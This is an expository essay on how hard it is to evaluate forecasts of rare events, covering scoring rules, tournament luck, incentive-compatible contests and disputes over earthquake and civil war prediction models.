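In a single place or country, 25 occurrences can take a very long time: at one every 200 years, 25 earthquakes like San Francisco's in 1906 would take 5,000 years. Pooling places or countries, where possible, shortens the wait a great deal. If an event strikes 1 percent of countries a year, and forecasters answer a question about each of 190 countries every January, 25 occurrences take about 13 years. That assumes the countries are independent, and it takes longer if the events come in regional waves.

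All of these figures use a normal approximation, which treats the average gain as if it followed a bell curve. This works well for hundreds of occurrences but less well for a handful, because counts are whole numbers and their distribution is lopsided. An exact calculation raises the 25 to about 34, and the 6 for a tripled forecast to about 10. Serafini and colleagues simulated earthquake data 10,000 times and found that intervals based on the normal approximation were usually somewhat too narrow for the log score. For the Brier score, the intervals were too narrow or too wide, depending on how far apart the two forecasts were.

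The likelihood ratio needs fewer occurrences. If one of the two forecasters is exactly right, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 still takes about ten occurrences on average, such as ten wars or ten pandemics.

### Two forecasts of nuclear war

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear war at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The disagreement matters because over a century the first forecast implies a 63 percent chance of war and the second about 10 percent.

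A year without a war gives a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 in favor of the second forecaster. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 330 quiet years in a row. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and those 80 quiet years favor the lower forecast by only about 2 to 1. Even if the true chance were 1 percent a year, the chance of 80 years without a war would be 45 percent.

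One war, though, would favor the first forecaster tenfold and cancel the evidence from about 250 quiet years. If it came just after the ratio reached 20 to 1 in the second forecaster's favor, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. So the evidence normally shifts very slowly toward whoever gave the lower probability, then jumps the other way if the event happens.

Tetlock and colleagues describe skeptics of their research who argue that we may have to wait centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated about such events, and that even then we would have only a single run of history to judge by. The arithmetic for this pair of forecasts supports the skeptics, and even understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the true risk stays the same for 330 years.

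### Brier and log scores at low probabilities

The two common scores rank forecasts of rare events differently. For an event with a true probability of 0.1 percent, the table shows each forecast's expected penalty minus the expected penalty for forecasting the true probability.

| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty (millionths) | Extra log penalty (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
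| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 81 | 6.7 |

The Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, and the log score depends mainly on their ratio. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, a forecast of zero has the same expected Brier score as a forecast of 0.2 percent, and a better one than any higher forecast. Under the log score, a forecast ten times too low is penalized nearly as much on average as one four times too high, and a forecast of zero has an infinite expected penalty because the event might happen.

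Serafini and colleagues chose 0.1 percent for a similar comparison because it is close to an estimate seismologists had made for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. They suggest choosing the score according to how the forecast will be used. If officials will sound an alarm whenever a forecast passes some threshold, false confidence that nothing will happen can lead to deaths, so the log score may be the better choice. The Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

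The log score's infinite penalty can make a very good forecaster indistinguishable from a useless one. Holliday, Nanjo and colleagues (2005), in *Earthquake forecasting and its verification*, compare a forecast that is perfect on 99 of 100 events but gives zero probability to the last with one that gives zero to all 100. Both score minus infinity, because a single zero for an event that happens outweighs the rest of the record.

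### Can a record expose inflated tail risks?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can greatly overestimate rare events without this ever showing in their record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1 percent. They estimate that F and G would each need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better.

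A footnote explains how to estimate the number of events needed to tell F and G apart. The two differ only on events whose true probability is below G's floor, ε = 0.01, and these are 1 percent of all events. On those events, F's average advantage is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is smaller by another factor of ε, so it is of order ε² and ε³. The variance of a single score is about 0.1 under both rules, so chance shifts the average over N events by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out from this variation, N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the log score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

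These are rough estimates, and an exact calculation changes one of them. F's average advantage over all events is ε²/4 under the log score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. The variance of a single score is 0.25 for the log score and about 0.04 for the Brier score. The required number is then about 2 trillion for the Brier score, close to the original estimate, and about 2 billion for the log score, some twenty times Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate. The log estimates differ mainly because the required number depends on the square of the advantage, so the factor of 4 missing from theirs becomes a factor of 16.

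A more important assumption is that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". Each forecaster's luck on ordinary events, such as coin-flip elections, then outweighs a tiny difference in the tail. If both answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical on 99 percent of them, so the difference in score on those questions is exactly zero whatever happens. Only the questions below 1 percent add noise. The number of questions needed for a 95 percent chance that F is ahead falls to about 110,000 under the log score and 80,000 under the Brier score.

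Nearly all of those questions still don't help tell F and G apart, because both give the same forecasts on them. If an evaluator asks only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 questions are enough.

| Set-up | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, exact advantage and variance | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
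| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is approximate. Its events have an average probability of half a percent, so the result depends on about five occurrences, and F's real chance of being ahead is closer to 93 percent than 95. Being ahead is also a weaker standard than passing a significance test. Requiring a 5 percent significance test with 80 percent power would more than double the numbers in the last two rows.

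Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable", because the worst exaggerations are the easiest to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen, and the likelihood ratio against the forecaster will reach 20 to 1.

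Their argument does hold for the records that forecasters actually have. The IARPA questions left out rare events, so F and G would give the same answers to all of them, and their records would be identical however many such questions they answered. To expose G, we would need many resolved questions about rare events, mostly independent of each other, that both forecasters answered. Weather services and seismologists can collect such questions. There are none for human extinction, and a forecaster's record on rare storms would help only if skill carries over from one kind of rare event to another.

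### Earthquake forecasts and the chance of reaching a verdict

Seismologists test rare-event forecasts through a global project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which compares forecasts with earthquakes that happen after the forecasts are made. CSEP also keeps the original forecasts so that anyone can rerun an experiment with better tests, according to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024).

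Serafini and colleagues asked how often such an experiment would favor one forecast over the other. They started with a simplified case of 10,000 cells, all with the same chance of an earthquake. One forecast gives each cell a 0.1 percent chance, which implies about ten earthquakes in total. The other gives a third of that, which implies about three. The researchers computed a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in score and stated a preference only if the interval excluded zero. Under the Brier score, this rule favors the higher forecast if more than 12 earthquakes occur and the lower one if fewer than two occur.

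In 70 to 85 percent of cases, the test could not choose between two forecasts that differed threefold, even with 10,000 cells. When the higher forecast was exactly right, the test identified it 21 percent of the time under the Brier score and 30 percent under the log score. When the lower forecast was right, the test identified it about 15 percent of the time under either score. It almost never picked the wrong forecast.

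The rule about occurrences explains why. The sample of ten thousand contains only about ten earthquakes if the higher forecast is right, and by the formula, telling a correct forecast from one a third as high takes about 56. Cutting the map into smaller cells would not help, because it would add no earthquakes. To learn more about the overall rate, seismologists need a larger region or a longer period.

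The researchers also ran these tests with the older pooled-betting score, which treats each forecast as a stake. If an earthquake occurs in a cell, a forecaster's reward is their probability divided by the average of all the forecasters' probabilities, minus one. If none occurs, the same formula applies to the probabilities of no earthquake. The score is proper when two forecasters compete directly, but not when there are three or more, or when evaluators rank models by how well each does against a common reference model. In those cases, a forecaster does best by erring in the opposite direction from the others, for example by giving too low a probability when theirs are too high.

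In the 10,000-cell example, the researchers added a reference model five times as high as the higher forecast and again assumed the higher forecast was exactly right. The probability that the betting score favored the higher forecast was then zero to four decimal places, and the score wrongly favored the lower forecast 33 percent of the time. The score would have favored the higher forecast only if more than 24 earthquakes had occurred, although that forecast predicts ten. The proper scores usually favored neither forecast, while the improper betting score often favored the wrong one.

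The researchers then tested a realistic case. They treated a published five-year forecast for 8,993 cells across Italy as the truth and compared it with scaled-up and scaled-down copies. The betting score was again biased toward forecasts that were too low. Real earthquakes also cluster in space and time, so the cells are not independent, and the paper recommends a test that allows for this.

Its most useful advice is to calculate, before any data arrive, the chance that they will clearly favor one forecast. The calculation needs only the two forecasts, the number of questions, the scoring rule and an assumption about which forecast is right. For the two nuclear forecasts, if 0.1 percent a year is right, no possible outcome over the next 30 years will favor it by 20 to 1. If 1 percent is right, a 20 to 1 ratio in its favor would require at least two nuclear wars in that time, and the chance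 of that is about 4 percent.

### The forecaster's dilemma

When events are rare, people are tempted to judge forecasters on the disasters and skip the quiet years, as newspapers often do after a crash. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines that praised economists who "predicted" the 2008 financial crisis or blamed weather services for missing a storm. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

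Judging forecasts only on the disasters rewards whoever always predicts disaster. Suppose ten catastrophes occur in 1,000 years, and one forecaster says 1 percent every year, which is right, while another says 99 percent. In the ten catastrophic years, the alarmist has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, against 0.98 for the good forecaster. Over all 1,000 years, the good forecaster averages 0.01 and the alarmist 0.97.

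Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal with less extreme forecasters. In their simulation, a quantity varied around an average that changed each time. One forecaster knew that average and forecast it. An "extremist" also knew it but always forecast 2.5 higher, more than twice the quantity's typical variation. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

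The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model that let its coefficients and volatility change over time did best. Over the roughly 10 percent of quarters with the weakest growth, a simple model with fixed volatility did best. Over the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, though it is very unlikely that they did.

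Dropping cases according to their outcome makes a proper scoring rule improper. If only disasters count, a forecaster scores best by always giving disaster a probability of 100 percent. Evaluators can safely group cases by forecast, as a calibration check does, but it is unfair to judge forecasters only on the cases where the event happened.

According to the paper, the only remedy is to score all the cases, including the quiet ones. Statisticians have designed weighted scores that stay proper while emphasizing extreme outcomes, and in the simulation these ranked the good forecaster first again. However, they add little statistical power. When the threshold for "extreme" is so high that no observation reaches it, the weighted scores the paper examined either stop distinguishing the forecasts or favor the one that gave extreme outcomes the lowest probability. Similarly, in the nuclear example,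 each quiet year favors the lower probability.

Better tools for evaluating forecasts of extreme outcomes exist, at least where data are plentiful. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to check whether such forecasts are reliable and applies it to rainfall in Europe. Rain falls often enough to provide plenty of extreme days, but wars are too rare to provide many extreme cases.

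### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

The best-known argument about rare events and forecasting tournaments is between Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project. In their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they distinguish yes-or-no questions from real exposures, where the loss can be of any size, and warn that using yes-or-no bets to protect against open-ended losses can be disastrous.

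Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates the point with a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up, yet has bet on it going down. The forecast and the bet are consistent if the market has a 90 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling 15 percent, because betting on a fall is then the better trade even though a rise is more likely.

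The formal version compares two quantities. Let K be a threshold, such as a million war deaths, and let P be the probability of a war that exceeds it. Multiplying K by P gives a rough estimate of the expected deaths from such wars, but it leaves out the deaths above a million. For quantities like human height, where extreme values are never far above the rest, the omission hardly matters when K is large. War deaths are fat-tailed, which means that a few enormous cases dominate the total. For a common family of fat-tailed distributions, the true expected loss exceeds K × P by a factor that approaches

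α / (α − 1)

as K grows, where α is the tail index, a number that is smaller when extreme cases are more common. With α at 2 the factor is 2, and with α at 1.15 it is almost 8. At 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the index for both pandemics and wars below 1. Deaths can't really be infinite, since the world's population sets a limit, but Taleb argues that such a remote ceiling makes little practical difference.

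A forecaster can be right about the chance of a war with more than a million deaths and still have no idea how many deaths to expect. Taleb claims more broadly that being good at yes-or-no questions doesn't lead to good decisions about open-ended losses, and may even be a bad sign.

The dispute became heated when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, referred to the superforecasting "masquerade" and said that using "sports-like" tournaments to assess extreme risks violates elementary probability theory. They recommended extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The Dutch use it to set the height of their dikes, planning for seas higher than any on record. Extreme value theory partly avoids the 25-occurrence rule, because large events that have happened provide evidence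 about larger ones that haven't, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data.

Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were never meant to assess extreme risks. They tried to show that the tournaments and Taleb's work fit together, using two curves that plot the trade-off between catching real threats and raising false alarms. On their rough estimates, a superforecaster who catches 50 percent of real threats raises a false alarm in 16 percent of cases without a real threat, compared with 31 percent for an ordinary forecaster. Tournaments improve the curve, and Taleb's work is about which point on it society should choose. However, someone who wants to miss almost nothing gains little from better forecasters. To catch 99 percent of threats, the superforecaster raises false alarms in 90 percent of the other cases and the ordinary forecaster in 96 percent.

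Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to lose power as events become rarer, and add that nobody knows where the benefit runs out. They also accept that estimating the risk of a war that kills millions would require other tools, such as forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and a log score that penalizes forecasters for missing very unlikely events.

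Taleb and his coauthors also concede that some risk claims are frivolous, so they limit strict precaution to fat-tailed processes that multiply, like contagion, and threaten whole systems. Tetlock and colleagues respond that nobody can separate frivolous claims from serious ones without judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, they argue, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. This is the strongest point in their reply, and the 2023 answer from Taleb and his coauthors doesn't address it directly.

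The 2020 paper also grants that the probability of exceeding a threshold can sometimes be forecast, and that the Brier score suits such forecasts, but it objects that this probability is of little use for managing risk. In 2023 Taleb and colleagues allowed that yes-or-no forecasts are compatible with probability theory for sports and elections. But they denied that the two programs are complementary, and said that the 2013 paper had argued the exact opposite. The 2013 paper's abstract is closer to their reading, since it stresses how badly yes-or-no bets capture real losses and doesn't mention that the two programs might work together.

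They also asked what a government would do differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15 to 17 percent. Tetlock and colleagues had asked about a larger change, namely what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1 to 10 percent. A change that large could well affect a decision, but nobody has shown that tournament methods can reliably produce one.

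The two sides in the dispute over yes-or-no questions and open-ended losses are partly discussing different subjects. Taleb's mathematics shows that a good probability is not enough to manage a fat-tailed risk. It doesn't show that one person's probability of nuclear war is as good as another's, or how to find out whose is better. Neither side believes that the tournament results so far show whose is better, so they are closer on that question than their language suggests.

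Each side also asked the other for results. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to disclose the returns of his crash-protection strategies as openly as they had disclosed their own scores. Taleb and colleagues replied that audited returns were available to qualified investors, but that a single track record proves nothing, especially when it can hide the risk of a rare disaster. They noted that the hedge funds with the best records turned out to be the most vulnerable in 2008.

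## Why the top-ranked forecaster or model may not be the best

The calculations so far compared two forecasters at a time, but most contests have hundreds of entrants. Over 100 questions, a very good forecaster will probably beat any given rival. To finish first, though, they have to beat every rival at once, including the luckiest, so the winner may not be one of the best.

### Aldous's tournament paradox

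Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. Ten questions had a true probability of 5 percent, ten had 15 percent, and so on up to 95 percent. The contestants differed only in the size of their errors, which ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. Each forecast was too high or too low by that contestant's error, with equal chance, and the lowest total Brier score won.

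In Aldous's simulated tournaments, the more accurate of two contestants usually scored better. A contestant with a typical error of 5 points beat one with an error of 10 points 77 percent of the time, and one with an error of 15 points 92 percent of the time. But the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestants never won.

A simpler tournament of 100 questions, in which every event has a true probability of 50 percent, shows how this happens. The perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on every question, as in the earlier comparison of forecasts of 50 and 60 percent, and so always finishes with 25. Another contestant says 40 or 60 percent at random and averages a total of 26. That total typically varies by about a point either way, so this contestant beats the perfect forecaster around 15 percent of the time.

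With ten such contestants, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is about 77 percent, and with 30 it is almost 99 percent. The perfect forecaster always scores 25, so luck can't improve the result. Adding more excellent forecasters hardly lowers these chances, because they all make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score, which Aldous describes as "as if there were just one such contestant".

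The same example explains why the winner tends to come from the middle of the field. A contestant with a typical error of s (0.1 for 10 points) has an average total of 25 + 100s², and the total has a standard deviation of 10s. To finish x points below 25, this contestant therefore needs luck of

x / (10s) + 10s

standard deviations. Aldous expects a winning score of around 23, two points better than perfect forecasting.

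| Typical error | Rank in accuracy | Luck needed to score 23 | Approximate chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50th | 4.5 standard deviations | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10 points | 100th | 3.0 | 1 in 700 |
| 14 points | 140th | 2.8 | 1 in 400 |
| 20 points | 200th | 3.0 | 1 in 700 |
| 30 points | 300th | 3.7 | 1 in 8,000 |

Accurate contestants' scores vary too little to reach 23, and inaccurate contestants' average scores are too far from it. More than a hundred contestants fall in between, and each has a small chance of reaching it.

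Sports tournaments don't work this way because mistakes in sport rarely help. A bad shot occasionally goes in off a defender, but it usually misses. In forecasting, saying 60 percent when the true probability is 50 percent improves a forecaster's score almost as often as it worsens it, and a hundred such errors worsen the total score by only one point on average.

The paradox depends on some contestants being very close to the truth. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 percentage points, the most accurate contestants became the likeliest winners, though by less than one might expect. This happened because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error. Over 100 questions, a contestant who errs by 10 percentage points has a total score that is on average only one point worse than a perfect forecaster's, while one who errs by 25 averages four points worse than one who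 errs by 15.

Aldous lists two unrealistic assumptions in the simulation: that contestants have no general tendency to forecast too high or too low and, more seriously, that their errors are independent across people and questions. Real contestants read the same news, so most of them are likely to be wrong in the same direction on any given question. If 300 people tend to err together, they have fewer separate chances of a lucky run than 300 who err independently, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often a mediocre forecaster wins.

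The likely winner also depends on the pattern of errors. In another version, half the contestants always forecast too high and the other half too low, with errors that again started at zero. One of the most accurate contestants usually won if about as many events happened as the true probabilities implied. If unusually many happened, a less accurate contestant who forecast too high could win instead, and if unusually few happened, one who forecast too low could.

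### Why good forecasters stay good

The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters from each year's top finishers, which assumes that a high finish is evidence of ability. Aldous thinks that this assumption "deserves some scrutiny". The project's own evidence for it is that the superforecasters stayed accurate. A 2015 paper by Mellers and other members of the team, quoted by Aldous, reports that they did so two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. They did not fall back toward the average, as people chosen for their luck would have. Analyses of the project's data also found that forecasting skill is fairly stable. People who had forecast well before, and people who took part more actively, were more likely to be accurate later.

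These findings are compatible with the paradox, since the typical winner in Aldous's simulation is a good forecaster but not one of the best. In the tournament where every probability is 50 percent, the average contestant can expect a total of 28 and the 100th most accurate can expect 26, where lower is better. If the 100th most accurate contestant wins one year by luck, that person will probably lose the title the next year but can still expect to score about two points better than average. A group of such winners could therefore beat the average year after year without including any of the best forecasters.

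Persistence therefore shows that the selection picked out people with more skill than average, but it is weaker evidence that they were the most skilled. Some of the superforecasters' later success may have come from working in elite teams with other strong forecasters after their selection, since the project had found that teamwork improves accuracy. Some may also have come from the effort of people who knew they had been chosen.

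How far the paradox applies to real tournaments depends on how close the best forecasters come to the true probabilities, which nobody can observe directly for one-off events. A high finish is much better evidence of skill if even the best are typically 15 points off than if they are nearly perfect. Aldous also points out that if selection is less effective than the project team believed, the team's other explanation for the project's success, that training works, looks stronger.

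A second round of questions is a good way to check a winner, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over. But the second round has to be long enough. In the 50 percent example, a contestant whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points beats a perfect forecaster about one time in seven over a second round of 100 questions, and about one time in 80 over 500.

### Prizes that reward exaggeration

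The contestants' errors in Aldous's simulation are accidental, but when only the winner gets a prize, contestants have a reason to add errors on purpose. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20 percent chance. If they report 95 percent instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80 percent. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster cares about finishing first and not about the score itself.

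Rare events strengthen the incentive to misreport in a forecasting contest. Suppose several forecasters each believe that a disaster has about a 1 percent chance. Whoever reports the lowest number wins if nothing happens, so someone who reports zero while the others report 1 percent will win about 99 percent of the time. If everyone follows this reasoning, all the forecasts will be close to zero, and the organizer will learn little about what the forecasters believe.

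Some contestants choose forecasts to improve their chance of placing near the top, rather than simply reporting their best estimates. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of the main American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained the winning method to Kaggle. Landgraf estimated each team's chance of winning each game, modeled "what the competitors are likely to submit", and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The Good Judgment Project created a milder incentive of the same kind by giving superforecasters a title and a paid trip to a conference.

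The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to their score. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organizers often prefer a single prize because it avoids many small payments and attracts attention, as Netflix's million-dollar prize for the best algorithm for predicting film ratings did. They prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has a limited number of possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones.

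They therefore propose choosing the winner by lottery, with better odds for better scores. With two forecasters and one event, a forecaster's chance of winning is

1/2 + (own score − rival's score) / 2,

where the score is one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. Because the rival's score only adds or subtracts an amount the forecaster can't influence, honesty is the best policy. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80 percent expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning by saying so, and only 49.4 percent by saying 95.

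The drawback is that the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than the worse one. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that guarantees honesty gives the better of two forecasters a higher chance of winning on a single event. For contests with more events, they suggest holding a separate lottery on each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, provided that the outcome of one event gives them no information about the others.

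Identifying the best forecaster takes far more questions with a lottery on each one, however. Suppose the true probability is always 50 percent, and one forecaster always says 50 while the other always says 60. Ranking them by total Brier score gives the better one a 95 percent chance of finishing first after about 270 questions. With lotteries, the better forecaster has a 50.5 percent chance of winning each one and needs about 27,000 questions for the same 95 percent chance of finishing first. An organizer with 100 questions and a single prize has to choose between encouraging honest forecasts and having a reasonable chance of identifying the best forecaster.

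Exaggeration does less harm if the organizer only wants a good combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a finding that, under a common model of how forecasters get their information, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This is because averaging honest forecasts gives an overly cautious result, which exaggeration offsets. But merging formulas like the Good Judgment Project's usually beat simple averaging, and they can use honest forecasts. Exaggeration has no such benefit when the goal is to rank the forecasters.

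### The dispute over civil war forecasts

A ranking of statistical models can still depend on luck and on how researchers measure accuracy, even though models don't exaggerate to win prizes. One example is a dispute that began with *Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis, 2020), which examined whether theories of conflict help to predict when civil wars will break out. Older models relied on features such as income, terrain and type of government, which change too slowly to show when a war will start. Blair and Sambanis used a large database of reported events, with more than 300 categories that range from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing, and picked out the kinds of events that theories of escalation treat as important. They reported that their "escalation" model forecast civil war onsets better than models that used the same sort of data more mechanically, and better than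 one based on countries' slow-changing features.

They measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which Tetlock and colleagues also used to compare superforecasters with ordinary ones. A model gives each country a probability of civil war for the coming month, and anyone issuing warnings has to choose a cutoff. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with 33 onsets. A cutoff of 50 percent caught only 2 of them, with no false alarms, while a cutoff of 10 percent caught 18, with 244 false alarms. The ROC curve covers every possible cutoff, plotting the share of real onsets the model flags against the share of peaceful cases it flags by mistake.

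The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen onset a higher probability than a randomly chosen peaceful case. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling every probability leaves it unchanged. It measures how well a model ranks countries by risk, but it can't detect the kind of error that the rule of 25 occurrences concerns.

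Blair and Sambanis reported an AUC of 0.85 for the escalation model, using smoothed curves. A curve drawn directly from the data is a staircase that rises one step for each onset. Smoothing replaces the staircase with a continuous curve by assuming that the model's probabilities, once transformed, follow one bell curve for wars and another for peaceful cases. The two curves are usually close when there are many onsets, but when there are few, the steps are far apart and the smooth curve depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption.

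Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) replied in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*. They said they had found several important mistakes, and that the main result was "entirely conditional" on the smoothed curves. With the empirical curves that most of the field uses, several of the models that ignored theory beat the escalation model.

Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, called the criticism false. They described the choice between smoothed and empirical curves as a minor technical question and said the critics' conclusions all depended on their own subjective choice of empirical curves. They also extended their analysis and reported that the escalation model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of measures. This is a weaker claim than the original one, that the model outperforms the others.

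### What eleven onsets can settle

The test data contained only 11 civil war onsets, so one onset can noticeably change an empirical AUC. The AUC is the average, across the 11 onsets, of the share of peaceful cases that the model ranked below each onset. If one onset drops from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUC falls by about 0.045.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Kapoor and Narayanan, reanalyzed the results, testing the escalation model against Blair and Sambanis's four baseline models and keeping the smoothed curves. The p-values are one-sided, so a value of 0.05 or less would count as evidence that the escalation model was better.

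| Model | 95% interval for AUC, one month ahead | p-value against escalation | 95% interval for AUC, six months ahead | p-value against escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 0.66–0.95 | | 0.64–0.93 | |
| Quad | 0.63–0.95 | 0.26 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.34 |
| Goldstein | 0.62–0.93 | 0.14 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.47 |
| Cameo | 0.65–0.95 | 0.34 | 0.58–0.92 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.65–0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60–0.92 | 0.25 |

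The escalation model was not significantly better than any of the others, even on the measure that Blair and Sambanis preferred. The models' intervals nearly coincide, and each includes scores ranging from mediocre to excellent. Kapoor and Narayanan did not correct for multiple comparisons, and doing so would have further weakened the case for the escalation model.

If the true one-month gaps equal those in the data, we estimate that a test with 80 percent power would need about 57 onsets to confirm the lead over the Goldstein model and about 390 to confirm the lead over the Cameo model. The first number is roughly 5 times as many onsets as the test period contained, and the second is roughly 35 times as many.

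Blair and Sambanis defended their result partly by showing that it held under many specifications. Such checks show whether a result depends on the researchers' choices, but every version uses the same 11 onsets, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold for a different set of wars. Recruiting more forecasters for the same 50 questions has the same limit. The two sides disagreed about which curve to use, but 11 onsets were too few for either curve to show which model was best, so Beger and colleagues' reversed ranking is no better supported than the original.

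### When the score itself is wrong

Larger gaps between models are not always reliable either. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 recent papers on civil war prediction that tested models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of them had serious errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had data leakage, which means that a model had access to information in testing that it would not have when making real forecasts.

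In one of the four papers, over 95 percent of the values in the test data were missing. The researchers filled them in with a procedure that used data on which cases had ended in war, so the filled-in values contained information about the outcomes the models were meant to predict. The reported AUC was 0.94 for their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and 0.83 for the best-known logistic model by Sambanis and a coauthor. After correction, the random forest's AUC was 0.64 and the logistic model's was 0.68.

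Another paper reported about 99 percent accuracy for its best models at predicting whether a country would be at war in a given year. Its baseline, a rule that always predicts peace, was right 86 percent of the time. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed variables that gave away the outcome, none of the models beat an equally simple rule, that a country at war last year will be at war this year, which was right 97.5 percent of the time. Nine of the 12 papers reported no significance test or measure of uncertainty for the difference between models.

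Simple rules are also hard to beat in real forecasting contests. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes an earlier competition to predict changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict. On common measures, a rule that always predicted no change beat most of the entries, and even the sophisticated models tended to miss conflicts that broke out in previously peaceful places. A model can therefore rank first in a contest and still be worse than a simple rule that nobody entered.

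### Two theories of communal violence

*The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier and Gottwick, 2026) uses forecasts to compare theories of communal violence in West Africa, such as the clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. In one group of theories, the causes are environmental, including droughts and competition for land. In another, the causes lie in governance, such as political favoritism and weak local institutions. Mittermaier and Gottwick divided the region into squares about 55 kilometers on a side and predicted whether communal violence would occur in each square in each quarter of 2020.

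One conflict-forecasting study observed violence in only about 3 percent of its cases, so it used a score that ignores the many grid squares where the model correctly predicted peace. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which tracks how many of the warnings are correct as the model catches more of the real cases. Random guessing scores roughly the share of cases in which violence occurs, rather than 0.5 as with the AUC. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) covers cases where violence is much rarer, and random guessing there scores about 0.005, so a score that looks very low can still be far better than chance.

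All the Munich models used data on population and nighttime lights, a rough measure of wealth. Adding either environmental or governance data improved the forecasts, and the environmental data helped more. But the differences disappeared when Mittermaier and Gottwick added the history of violence in and around each square, so the first comparison did not show that the environmental theories were better. They used a random forest, which has a random component, and rerunning the same model often changed the score more than adding either theory's data did.

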